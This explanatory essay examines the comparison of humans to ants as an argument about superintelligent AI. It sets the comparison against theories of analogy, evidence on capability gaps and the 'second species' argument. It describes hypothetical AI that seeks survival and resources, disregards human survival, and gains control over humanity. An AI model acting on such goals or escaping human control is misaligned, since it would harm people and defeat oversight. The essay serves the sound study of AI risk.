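# Comparing humans to ants: what the analogy shows about the gap between people and a far more capable AI

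## The comparison, where it came from, and how to test an analogy

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare humanity to ants. They say a much more capable AI could treat humans roughly as humans treat an ant colony, not hating them but destroying them if they were in the way of something it was doing. They mean a future superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field that matters.

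### Hawking, Harris and Musk

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave one of the best-known versions of the comparison in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had written that his classes kept turning to evil robots, while he thought the real danger was that complicated code is unpredictable. Hawking agreed that malice was the wrong thing to fear and said the real risk was competence. He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. The person in charge need not hate ants to flood the anthill, which is "too bad for the ants."

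Hawking wrote that trouble follows if the goals of a superintelligent AI "aren't aligned with ours", and he ended by asking that students work on making AI beneficial. His ant comparison is a warning about a position to avoid rather than a forecast.

Hawking used the anthill only to illustrate the absence of malice, and he addressed the size of the gap and the source of the conflict in two other answers. In one, he wrote that AI able to improve itself could end up exceeding human intelligence by more than human intelligence exceeds that of snails. In the other, he cited the researcher Steve Omohundro to explain that a very intelligent AI will probably try to survive and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal, and that some of those resources may be ones people need.

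A year later, in the talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris used all three. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, summarised it for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Harris said that people do not hate ants or go out of their way to harm them, and that "sometimes we take pains not to harm them", as when we step over them on the pavement. People "annihilate them without a qualm" only when the ants seriously conflict with a human goal, such as putting up a building. He worried that machines could one day treat humans with "similar disregard".

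Harris's remark about the pavement complicates the comparison. Strictly, indifference means giving another's survival no weight, but a person who steps over an ant gives it some weight, though very little. So the people in Harris's example care slightly about ants, but not enough to spare them when that would mean giving up much. His example doesn't show how much an AI would have to give up to spare people.

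Elon Musk gave his version of the comparison in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*. He says an AI need not be evil to destroy humanity. If humanity is in the way of its goal, it will do so as a matter of course, just as people building a road destroy an anthill in its path without hating ants: "We're just building a road. And so goodbye ant hill." Ducharme (2018) covered the documentary on its release in April 2018, in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*. GearBrain's *Elon Musk is warning about AI. Again* has the fullest wording of the passage, and Fox Business' *Elon Musk* prints it with small differences.

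Elsewhere in the film he warns of an "immortal dictator" from whom nobody could escape. This is a different danger. People are helpless in both cases, but a dictator wants subjects and has to keep at least some of them alive, whereas a road crew doesn't care whether there are any ants in the field.

### Martians, rabbits and atoms

The comparison is much older than research on AI. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a novel about a Martian invasion of England, an artilleryman tells the narrator in the chapter *The Man on Putney Hill* that there never was a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". Ants, he says, build their cities and have their wars and revolutions until men want them out of the way. He then corrects himself and calls people "eatable ants", because the Martians seem to want them for food. He now expects the Martians to cage people, breed them selectively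 and perhaps keep a few as pets, since a stronger party that has a use for the weaker one will keep a stock of it.

The artilleryman also notices a disanalogy, a difference between the two cases that bears on the conclusion. He says people might pull through if they were the size of ants, but ships, guns and cities are too bulky. He decides to live like an ant anyway. He plans for his band to move into the London drains, steal nothing and clear out whenever the Martians come near, and he trusts that the Martians will not hunt "harmless vermin" once they have all they want. The comparison makes him despair of winning but also gives him hope of surviving. Wells does not endorse that hope. The narrator is dazzled at first, but then finds that the artilleryman has spent a week on a burrow the narrator could have dug in a day.

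Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, carried the idea over to machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, started from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, the design of machines among them. Good expected such a machine to design better ones, and hoped it would be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge thought this too comfortable. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". (Later writers often choose gorillas, whose survival now turns on human decisions.)

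Vinge's sentence is about who controls whom and implies nothing about extermination. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would come afterwards. He suggested considering the different ways people relate to animals, and he doubted that extinction was the most frightening possibility. He also distinguished a superhuman mind that merely runs faster than a human mind from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. Superintelligence as defined above could be of either kind. The ant comparison suggests the second, because a faster ant would presumably still not understand a dam.

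In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press), Yudkowsky (2008) did not use an animal comparison. He wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Caplan (2016) quotes a later restatement by Yudkowsky in which leaving people alive is simply a disadvantage to the machine.

The ant comparison is still in use. Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a book on people growing up with AI, finds it plausible that within 200 years humans "might seem like ants" to superintelligences and "be disposed of easily, even inadvertently". He then argues against this catastrophe. He writes that machines do best in a cold vacuum and don't need a wet planet, and that people already spend their days building data centres and chips for them. To support the ant comparison,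 he asks how much anyone worries about a hornets' nest they destroy. This is an odd example, because people destroy hornets' nests to avoid being stung, whereas the ants in Hawking's anthill threaten nobody.

### Four claims in one comparison

These speakers make four different claims with the same insects, and a listener who grants one of them has not yet granted the others.

The plainest claim is that the capability gap, the difference between two parties in what they can bring about, will be vast. Examples are Hawking's comparison to snails and Harris's remark that machines may exceed people in ways that people cannot imagine.

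Speakers also claim that the weaker party cannot protect itself. This is a separate claim from the one about the size of the gap, because a party can be far behind and still have some defence, as the artilleryman believed when he gave up on victory and planned to hide. Harris argues separately that the weaker party is defenceless. He supposes a machine that thinks a million times faster than its makers and so does 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, and asks how anyone could understand such a mind, "much less constrain" it.

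Hawking and Musk used the ant comparison mainly to claim that a stronger party can destroy a weaker one without malice. It does not follow that an AI without malice will do harm. For that to happen, the AI's plans must conflict with human survival, and the AI must give that survival too little weight to change the plans. Speakers tend to move quickly from "does not hate" to "does not care", as Hawking does within a single sentence.

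Last, the analogy assumes that the stronger party has no reason to bargain. Hawking, Harris and Musk don't state this in their ant passages, but their audiences fill it in because people don't bargain with ants. The conclusion depends on it, since builders who wanted something that only living ants could provide would hesitate to flood the valley. Vinge came close to this point when he mentioned Good's proposed rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He liked the rule but found it hard to say what the superior would gain by following it.

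Stock's extract shows that someone can accept some of the claims and reject others. He accepts that the gap may become enormous and that people could not defend themselves, but he denies that the stronger party would have no use for the weaker one. His optimism rests largely on that denial, yet even in his own account people may not stay useful for long. He goes on to describe an AI that waits a century while people build robots able to do every human job, then switches itself off and leaves the world dark.

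### Source, target and the link between them

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the unfamiliar case the target. Here the source is humans and ants, and the target is AI and humans. Humans are therefore the stronger party in the source and the weaker party in the target.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. If that is right, the comparison with ants requires only that the relation between the stronger party and the weaker one match, so it is no objection that people are not insects or that a computer is not a person.

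*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. The source and the target are alike in some known ways, and the source has a further feature, so we conclude that the target has that feature or a similar one, though this never follows with certainty.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid out arguments by analogy in a table with a column for each case. Each row shows where the two cases agree or differ, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected, usually by cause and effect. The rows fall into three groups, whose names Bartha credits to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features that people already accept as present in both cases, the negative analogy is the set of accepted differences, and the neutral analogy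 is the set of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The conclusion starts out in the neutral group, since otherwise there would be no need to argue for it.

For the ant comparison the table looks something like this:

| Feature | Source: ants and humans | Target: humans and AI | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in ability | Humans far outdo ants in planning, tools and knowledge | A superintelligence far outdoes humans in nearly every field | Positive, but only by definition; how wide the gap would be is neutral |
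| Self-protection | A colony cannot stop a dam or a road | Humans could not stop the AI | Neutral |
| Malice | Builders do not hate ants | The AI does not hate humans | Neutral |
| Concern | Some people step around ants when it costs little | The AI gives human survival a little weight, or none | Neutral |
| Conflict | The colony occupies land that builders want | Humans use land, energy and materials that the AI wants | Neutral |
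| Bargaining | Nobody can put terms to ants | Humans and AI systems can exchange offers in language | Negative |
| Origin | Ants did not make humans | Humans design and train AI systems | Negative |
| Outcome | Builders destroy the colony | The AI destroys humanity | Neutral: this is the conclusion |

Most of the rows are neutral because nobody has observed the target system. Thomas Reid had a similar problem in 1785, when he argued that the other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Bartha reports that Susan Stebbing found the argument "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the properties that might matter. Both reactions apply to the ant analogy, which can support a modest conclusion despite our ignorance of the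 target, but not a bold one.

Only relevant similarities and differences should count when judging the analogy, so it would be a mistake to score the table by counting rows. Bartha illustrates this with a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Being the same colour as another swan and being congruent with another line segment are relations with the same formal structure, but nobody should infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of the same colour do. By the same reasoning, an irrelevant difference, such as the ant's six legs, doesn't weaken the analogy.

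Hesse therefore required observable similarities between source and target, a causal connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no essential difference between the two. Scientists once developed the theory of heat on the model of a flowing fluid. The analogy failed her last requirement when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. Bartha thinks she was on the right track but too strict, and he objects that a difference is essential only relative to a particular conclusion. The ant comparison supports his objection, since the human ability to negotiate, which ants lack, is irrelevant to whether the capability gap could be vast but matters a great deal to whether an AI would have a reason to bargain.

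Bartha's own test has two parts. First, the arguer must state a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the further feature. Bartha calls this the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy. He calls this the potential for generalization. In his geometric example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would test this guess by listing the features that the proof for rectangles uses and checking whether any of them is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions, rather than by asking how much rectangles look like boxes.

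We can do the same for Hawking's anthill. The colony drowns because the builders want a reservoir in the valley where it lives, and the ants can neither stop the work nor get out of the way. The builders get nothing from the ants that flooding would take away, and any concern they have for ants is too weak to make them build elsewhere.

Superior intelligence is not part of that explanation, though it is the reason humans can build dams and ants cannot interfere. If the same engineers were not building a reservoir, they would leave the colony alone. So the short form of the argument (people are cleverer than ants and destroy them, AI will be cleverer than people, therefore AI will destroy people) fails the first half of Bartha's test, because it leaves out the facts that connect the cleverness to the destruction. A better version would include those facts and test whether each also holds between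 AI and people. The two known differences in the table then become serious objections, since ants cannot make the builders an offer and had no say in what the builders would want.

The philosopher John Norton goes further than Bartha. He thinks that no general template can certify an argument from analogy, and that each one rests on particular facts about the target, which somebody has to find out. On his view, we could eventually stop discussing the ants, because the argument would depend on facts about AI systems.

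### Illustration, possibility and likelihood

How strictly to apply these tests depends on whether the speaker is using the ant analogy to clarify a claim, to prove that something is possible, or to give evidence that it is likely.

Hawking's reply to the teacher is mostly an illustration. The students took "dangerous AI" to mean evil AI, and he used the anthill to offer them another meaning. An illustration succeeds if the listener understands the claim, but it gives no reason to believe the claim.

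The ant analogy is strongest as a proof of possibility, which needs only one real case. People who flood an anthill by building a dam are a counterexample to the claim that no agent does great harm without wanting to. The differences between ants and people hardly matter here, because the claim covers agents of every kind. But the example shows only that a capable agent can destroy weaker creatures without ill will. We can't learn from ants whether anyone can build a sufficiently capable AI, or whether humans would be as helpless against it as ants are against a dam.

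Evidence that something is likely is much harder to get, and an analogy offered as such evidence must meet all of Bartha's conditions. His entry also describes a standard between possibility and probability. Calling a hypothesis plausible can mean that it deserves some definite degree of belief, or only that there is enough reason to take it seriously and investigate. On Bartha's reading, Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals in the second way. The analogy made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and Darwin then tested the hypothesis against a large number of facts. The ant comparison can reasonably be used in the same way, to identify destruction through indifference as a danger worth studying, but the study itself has to draw on other evidence.

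Harris's talk shows how a speaker can slide from one use of the analogy to another. He calls his scenario "likely to occur" and tells anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming to find the fault in one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. If all three hold, people will eventually build machines far more capable than themselves, but it doesn't follow that those machines would treat people as builders treat ants. Harris says that even the slightest divergence between the machines' goals and ours could destroy us, and he supports that claim with the ant comparison.

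### What a choice of metaphor does to policy

Comparisons also affect what governments do. *AI is Like…*, an Institute for Law & AI literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, including brain, tool, alien, slave and weapon, and notes which policy questions each one raises. According to Maas, metaphors affect what engineers and investors choose to build, which effects scholars study, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame their options, and how legislators and courts treat the technology.

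In one of his cases, international lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison leads to a different view of whether the weapons are legal. Another case comes from American copyright suits, where plaintiffs call image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's work. Their opponents compare the generators to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would imply that training a model does not infringe copyright.

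The effect has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read a description of crime as a beast and others as a virus. Those who read "beast" leaned towards law and order, and those who read "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health, but a majority in both groups still favoured law and order.

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. That seems fair when the metaphor is an illustration, but it is too lenient when someone offers the metaphor as evidence, because an argument from analogy can fail outright. Maas does warn that an analogy may miss a key trait of the technology or suggest one it doesn't have, and that settling on a single analogy leads people to overlook others.

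Maas's 55 analogies do not include humanity as ants. The nearest are AI as an animal, where the AI is the weaker creature and people ask what protection it deserves, and AI as a driver of catastrophic risk, which raises the question of whether to halt its development. A legislator who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which, Maas notes, may do nothing about risks that arise while a system is still in development. The ant analogy would probably lead a legislator to focus almost entirely on that stage, because ants have no remedy once the valley starts to flood. Alignment (making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend and value) and a halt to development would both seem urgent. Liability, contracts and inspection after release would seem nearly pointless, since they all assume that somebody can still hold the stronger party to terms.

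## The capability gap: is an AI to us as we are to ants?

The ant comparison fits only if the gap is about as wide as the one Hawking illustrated with snails. But "far more capable" can mean several things. A machine could be better than people in kind or merely faster, as Vinge pointed out, or it could do more work because many copies ran at once.

### Counting brain cells

Popular lists give an ant about 250,000 neurons and a human 86 billion, about 340,000 times as many. The ant figure is probably too high. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge*, estimated brain cell numbers for ants, bees and wasps when few such estimates existed for any insect. They blended each brain into a liquid that left only the cell nuclei whole, stained the nuclei, counted those in a small sample and scaled up. Godfrey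 and Gronenberg, in *Ant brains*, give a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 cells, depending on the species and its size. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, reports an estimate of about 90,000 for a desert harvester ant common in Arizona.

The human figure is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains. He calculated that such a small sample shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. Another group's data, from using the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, put the average between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. If we combine the extremes of all these ranges, a person has between 400,000 and 2 million times as many brain cells as an ant, so a million is a fair round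 number.

Neuron counts don't translate directly into capability, so they don't show that people are a million times as capable as ants, or that an AI would need a similar multiple of the human brain to stand in the same relation to us. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. All but about 6 billion are in the cerebellum, and this concentration may be related to specialised senses and movement. A fruit fly has about twice as many brain cells as a worker ant of one species, though the ant weighs thirteen times as much. Godfrey and Gronenberg think the main reason is that flying takes a lot of fast visual processing. *Arthropod spatial cognition* mentions a wasp with only 215 brain neurons that still have nuclei, from a group of tiny insects that fly, mate and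 search for hosts.

Neuron counts are some guide to ability. Some neuroscientists think human abilities may simply reflect our having the most neurons of any primate. But people have only about three times as many as gorillas, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, and no gorilla can design a dam or object to one. So three times as many neurons, along with whatever else differs between the two brains, was enough to produce the kind of gap we are discussing. It didn't take a factor of a million, and even that factor isn't always enough. A million harvester ants have about 90 billion brain cells between them, roughly as many as one person, and they couldn't design a dam together.

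### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", and can do intellectual work that people, in practice, cannot. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* summarises the chapter for an online reading group, and Chen's *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (2023) quotes the definitions.

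Only a quality superintelligence would resemble the humans in the ant comparison. Bostrom explains this kind of superintelligence by contrasting humans with other animals. Ants already have the benefit of working in large groups, and speeding them up would help them no more than it helped Vinge's fast dog.

Adding workers helps most when they can do different parts of a job at the same time. In Grace's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Large organisations also tend to react slowly. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee may step in, but no faster than a person guarding their own gum. The company used its intelligence to put an employee there, which may have taken months or years to arrange.

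Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about how much extra minds add. One said he had counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, because scientists cannot absorb or even notice most of what other scientists produce. Another, who worked on graphene, said that the easy discoveries run out, because the first measurements were simple and won a Nobel Prize, while each later experiment had to be much harder. This evidence is informal, but the disagreement matters for AI. If organisation is the bottleneck, a million copies of one program might avoid it, since Bostrom expects that digital minds could share goals and, in some designs, memories. But if the problems themselves get harder, the copies would face the same difficulty as the scientists.

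Only part of the human lead over ants comes from the quality of human minds. A person who grew up alone could not build a dam. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* reports Bostrom's reply that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills beyond those of other clever animals, so human achievement owes a lot to better minds and not only to living in a huge society. This is convincing, but a band of hunter-gatherers could not flood a valley to make a reservoir either. The engineers in Hawking's example depend on both a better kind of mind and several thousand years of other people's work. An AI might likewise get most of its lead from numbers and accumulated knowledge, and only a little from the quality of its mind.

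Nobody knows how much room there is above the human level, but Bostrom thinks there is a great deal. In a passage quoted on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, he says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because we were the first to reach that threshold. He adds that machine components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and that designers can use more of them than would fit in a skull. An essay in Persuasion replies that self-improvement cannot accelerate forever, since nearly every real process settles into a state where no further improvement is possible. Both could be right, because the essay's argument doesn't imply that improvement would stop near the human level.

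Bostrom also argues that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a machine that is only faster than us could use its extra time to design one that is qualitatively smarter.

### A person who thinks a thousand times faster

Suppose an AI thinks exactly like a good engineer, but a thousand times faster. In one day, it can do 1,000 days of thinking, or about two years and nine months' worth. The table gives the same conversion for two larger speedups that Bostrom uses.

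| Time on the clock | Thinking time at 1,000 times human speed | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| One hour | 6 weeks | 14 months | 114 years |
| One day | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,700 years |

Bostrom gives the example of a brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. He says that at 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

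Even the factor of 1,000 gives the engineer a large advantage. If it never needs rest, it can do 24,000 hours of work in a day, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year twelve years. While a committee meets for two hours to discuss it, it has the equivalent of nearly three months to prepare. When someone pauses for five seconds before answering a question, it has the equivalent of more than 80 minutes to consider every likely answer and plan a reply to each.

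It doesn't get everything done a thousand times sooner, because it still has to wait for deliveries, for concrete to set and for people to reply. Let *p* be the share of a project that consists of thinking and *k* the factor by which thinking speeds up. The project as a whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up half of a project, a mind 1,000 times faster than ours finishes it only about twice as fast. If thinking takes up nine-tenths, the same mind finishes about 9.9 times as fast, and a mind a million times faster than ours would raise that only to about 10. The advantage is largest in work that is almost all thought, such as mathematics, software, planning and persuasion in writing. Grace notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, and that the mind could cope in part by being very small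 or by living in a virtual world.

People could also still understand what the fast engineer did. Suppose a reader can check a design ten times faster than an ordinary engineer can produce one. That reader would need 100 days to check one day of the fast engineer's output, so a single supervisor would soon fall far behind, but 100 readers could keep up. Adding people can therefore close a gap in speed, at least for a while, but no number of ants could check the plans for a dam.

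### Can there be a second gap of the same kind?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks a gap like the one between people and ants can occur only once. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes his reply.

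Deutsch argues that tools can supply any capacity that human brains lack. People can make up for limited speed or memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If people lacked a capacity that no tool could supply, they would be unable to explain part of the world even with unlimited help. Deutsch rejects this because he holds that the world is explicable and that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. In his view, an AI with general intelligence would also be a universal explainer, but it could not be more universal than people. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Ep 35*, a podcast interview, summarizes his position as the view that there is "no categorical difference" between humans and a superintelligent AI.

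A well-established idea in the theory of computing supports the first part. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. As far as anyone knows, it can carry out any computation that any physical machine can. A patient person with enough paper can follow the same rules by hand. Bostrom concedes this in a note to his chapter, and the discussion of his book raises the question of whether quality is anything more than speed if people can, very slowly, work through anything a quality superintelligence can compute.

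One answer is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A reader of the post on Deutsch points out that he could have learned the necessary symbol-shuffling in kindergarten and then performed any computing step put in front of him, with no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. So the universality of computing doesn't establish the universality of explanation. Deutsch needs the further claim that a person who can compute anything can also come to understand anything.

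Deutsch's evidence for that claim is mostly the record of science. People have explained stars and atoms, which their ancestors had no need to understand. But this record is a biased sample, because it would leave out anything people could not understand. Still, Rees's side has no example of a truth that people could never grasp, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce one. Whether a second gap is possible in principle remains open, and Deutsch's view is a serious one.

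The more damaging reply is that even if he is right in principle, that may not help in practice, because the principle ignores how long the work would take. A person who carried out one step of a computation every second without stopping would need about 32 years to do what a processor running at a billion steps a second does in one second. In 80 years, they would get through about two and a half seconds of the processor's work. Strong chess players can usually understand a program's winning move after the game, and anyone with unlimited time could find the best move by checking every continuation. Chess programs still beat the world's best players, because nobody can check every continuation during a game.

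Deutsch could answer that the contest would be between one AI and people with powerful computers of their own. This is a good answer as long as those computers do what their owners want, which is the alignment problem again, and the owners don't slow them down too much. If a person has to understand and approve each move, then by Amdahl's law the time that person takes limits how fast the partnership can work, however fast the computers are.

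The universality objection defeats one version of the ant comparison, in which an AI's plans would be as meaningless to us as a dam is to ants. If Deutsch is right, people could understand what the AI was doing, recognise it as a threat and follow an explanation of it. They could also negotiate with it, which ants cannot do. But people can still lose a contest they understand if they work out each move too late.

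### One scale or many

All of this assumes that one thing can be more intelligent than another, which several critics deny. The essay in Persuasion argues that no one can measure intelligence and compare it between machines and people, and that calling something intelligent is a subjective judgement, like calling it beautiful. The essayist cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who in 1983 proposed separate logical, linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal intelligences. The essayist also argues that doing well in a law exam doesn't make a machine a competent lawyer, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

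Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made a similar case in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Animals can't be ranked on a single scale with humans at the top. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to a different confusion, between intelligence and skill. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it has had. By this definition, a program trained on millions of chess games can be highly skilled at chess but not very intelligent, if it would need millions of games to learn anything else. Chollet still wants to measure intelligence,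 but with tests of how efficiently a system learns. This matters for the ant comparison because people in a conflict with an AI would create new situations by changing their tactics, and a system with great skill but little ability to learn might then do badly.

Those who warn about AI can accept much of this and still reply that the choice of scale doesn't matter if the AI's lead is broad enough. Suppose we score an AI and a person on every ability that matters. If the AI scores higher on all of them, it comes out ahead however we weight them, and we don't have to decide what intelligence is. The weights matter only if the AI scores higher on some abilities and the person on others. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, makes the point less formally. He agrees that there is no single unarguable measure of intelligence, but says that a submarine doesn't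 paddle its fins and still goes faster than any fish.

The ant comparison itself supports this reply. Ants are better than people at following scent trails, but that makes no difference to the anthill in the valley, because the builders don't need to follow scent trails. The abilities in which the weaker party still leads matter only if the stronger party needs them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) respond similarly to the related objection that intelligence is only a jumble of separate tricks, each useful for one kind of task. They reply that a machine that had mastered all of our tricks would still be dangerous.

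But this reply shows only who is ahead. If one party leads in everything, we can rank the two without a common scale, but the critics are right that we can't say how far apart they are. Grace remarks that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by any particular factor. Nobody has a unit for measuring whether an AI is "as far above us as we are above ants". We can still say that an AI might be able to do things that matter to us and that we cannot do or prevent. Whether that would give it power over people is a separate question.

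### What the measurements show in 2026

Today's AI systems are ahead of people in some abilities and far behind in others. Smith noted in February 2026 that AI could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve difficult open problems in mathematics on its own and get top marks in graduate courses, but that it lacked long-term memory and could not learn on the fly. These gaps would be odd in a person, and the ability to learn on the fly is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. Smith expects developers to close both gaps eventually.

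METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tries to measure their progress with a single number, the time horizon. It gives systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, lists a horizon of about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

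That growth is very fast, but the measure has limits. A 50% success rate is much lower than most employers would accept from a person. In March 2026, METR found that its method had overstated the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. It also considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable, because its current task set has too few long tasks. The horizon doesn't measure speed, either. A system with a 16-hour horizon can often do a job that takes a person two working days, and it may finish much faster.

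Anthropic's figures for its own work show the same unevenness. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the second estimate, and no outsider has confirmed either number. If they are roughly right, Claude writes most of the company's code, but people still lead most of its research.

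None of these figures could show a gap like the one between people and ants. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, so a task that no person could finish has no length on its scale. The solutions to open mathematical problems come closer to showing one, because the AI did something people had tried and failed to do. But mathematicians can still read these proofs and look for mistakes.

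## From greater capability to dependence on the stronger party

Being better than someone at a task doesn't by itself give power over them. Chess programs beat every human player, but no player has to obey one. People who warn that greater capability could give AI power over humans usually point to other animals, many of which now depend on human decisions for their survival. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this the "second species" argument in 2020, in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Ngo wrote that intelligence lets people run complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control more of the world than any other species does. The argument is that AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks people rely on to keep that control, and that if those AIs don't want to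 obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

### The argument in numbered premises

AI Impacts, a research group, collects arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival or its long-term future. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* breaks the second species argument into steps, roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans are better at thinking and coordinating.
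2. So if another "species" appeared with abilities superior to ours, it would come to dominate us in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be a species of that kind.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Step 1 is a claim about history, and step 2 turns it into a general rule. By Bartha's test, step 2 is sound only if the abilities in step 1 explain human dominance and would have the same effect again. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an earlier version from AI Impacts, credited only "cognitive abilities" and left out coordination. It also drew a stronger conclusion, that humans would lose control over the future and that the future would then lose most of its value. These are separate losses, and the history of other animals is relevant mainly to the loss of control.

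Ngo's own version has different premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with ours, so the AIs will aim at outcomes people don't want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo defends only the claim that there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. In his conclusion, he ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the ones before it. He is most confident that people will build such AIs, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. All four premises have to hold, so someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier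 ones, would give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

Unlike AI Impacts' list, Ngo's includes the requirement that the new "species" want things. He writes that human success took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. People took over the gorillas' forests because they wanted land, timber and meat. An AI with no large-scale goals could be far more capable than we are and never compete with us for anything. Ngo admits that his arguments about what AIs will want may rely too much on treating them like people, though he sees no clear way to reason about such systems without doing some of that.

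### Gorillas in a reserve

The best-known form of the argument is a sentence from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of our species would likewise come to depend on what a machine superintelligence did. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, called this "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He told Danny Fortson of *The Times* of London that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

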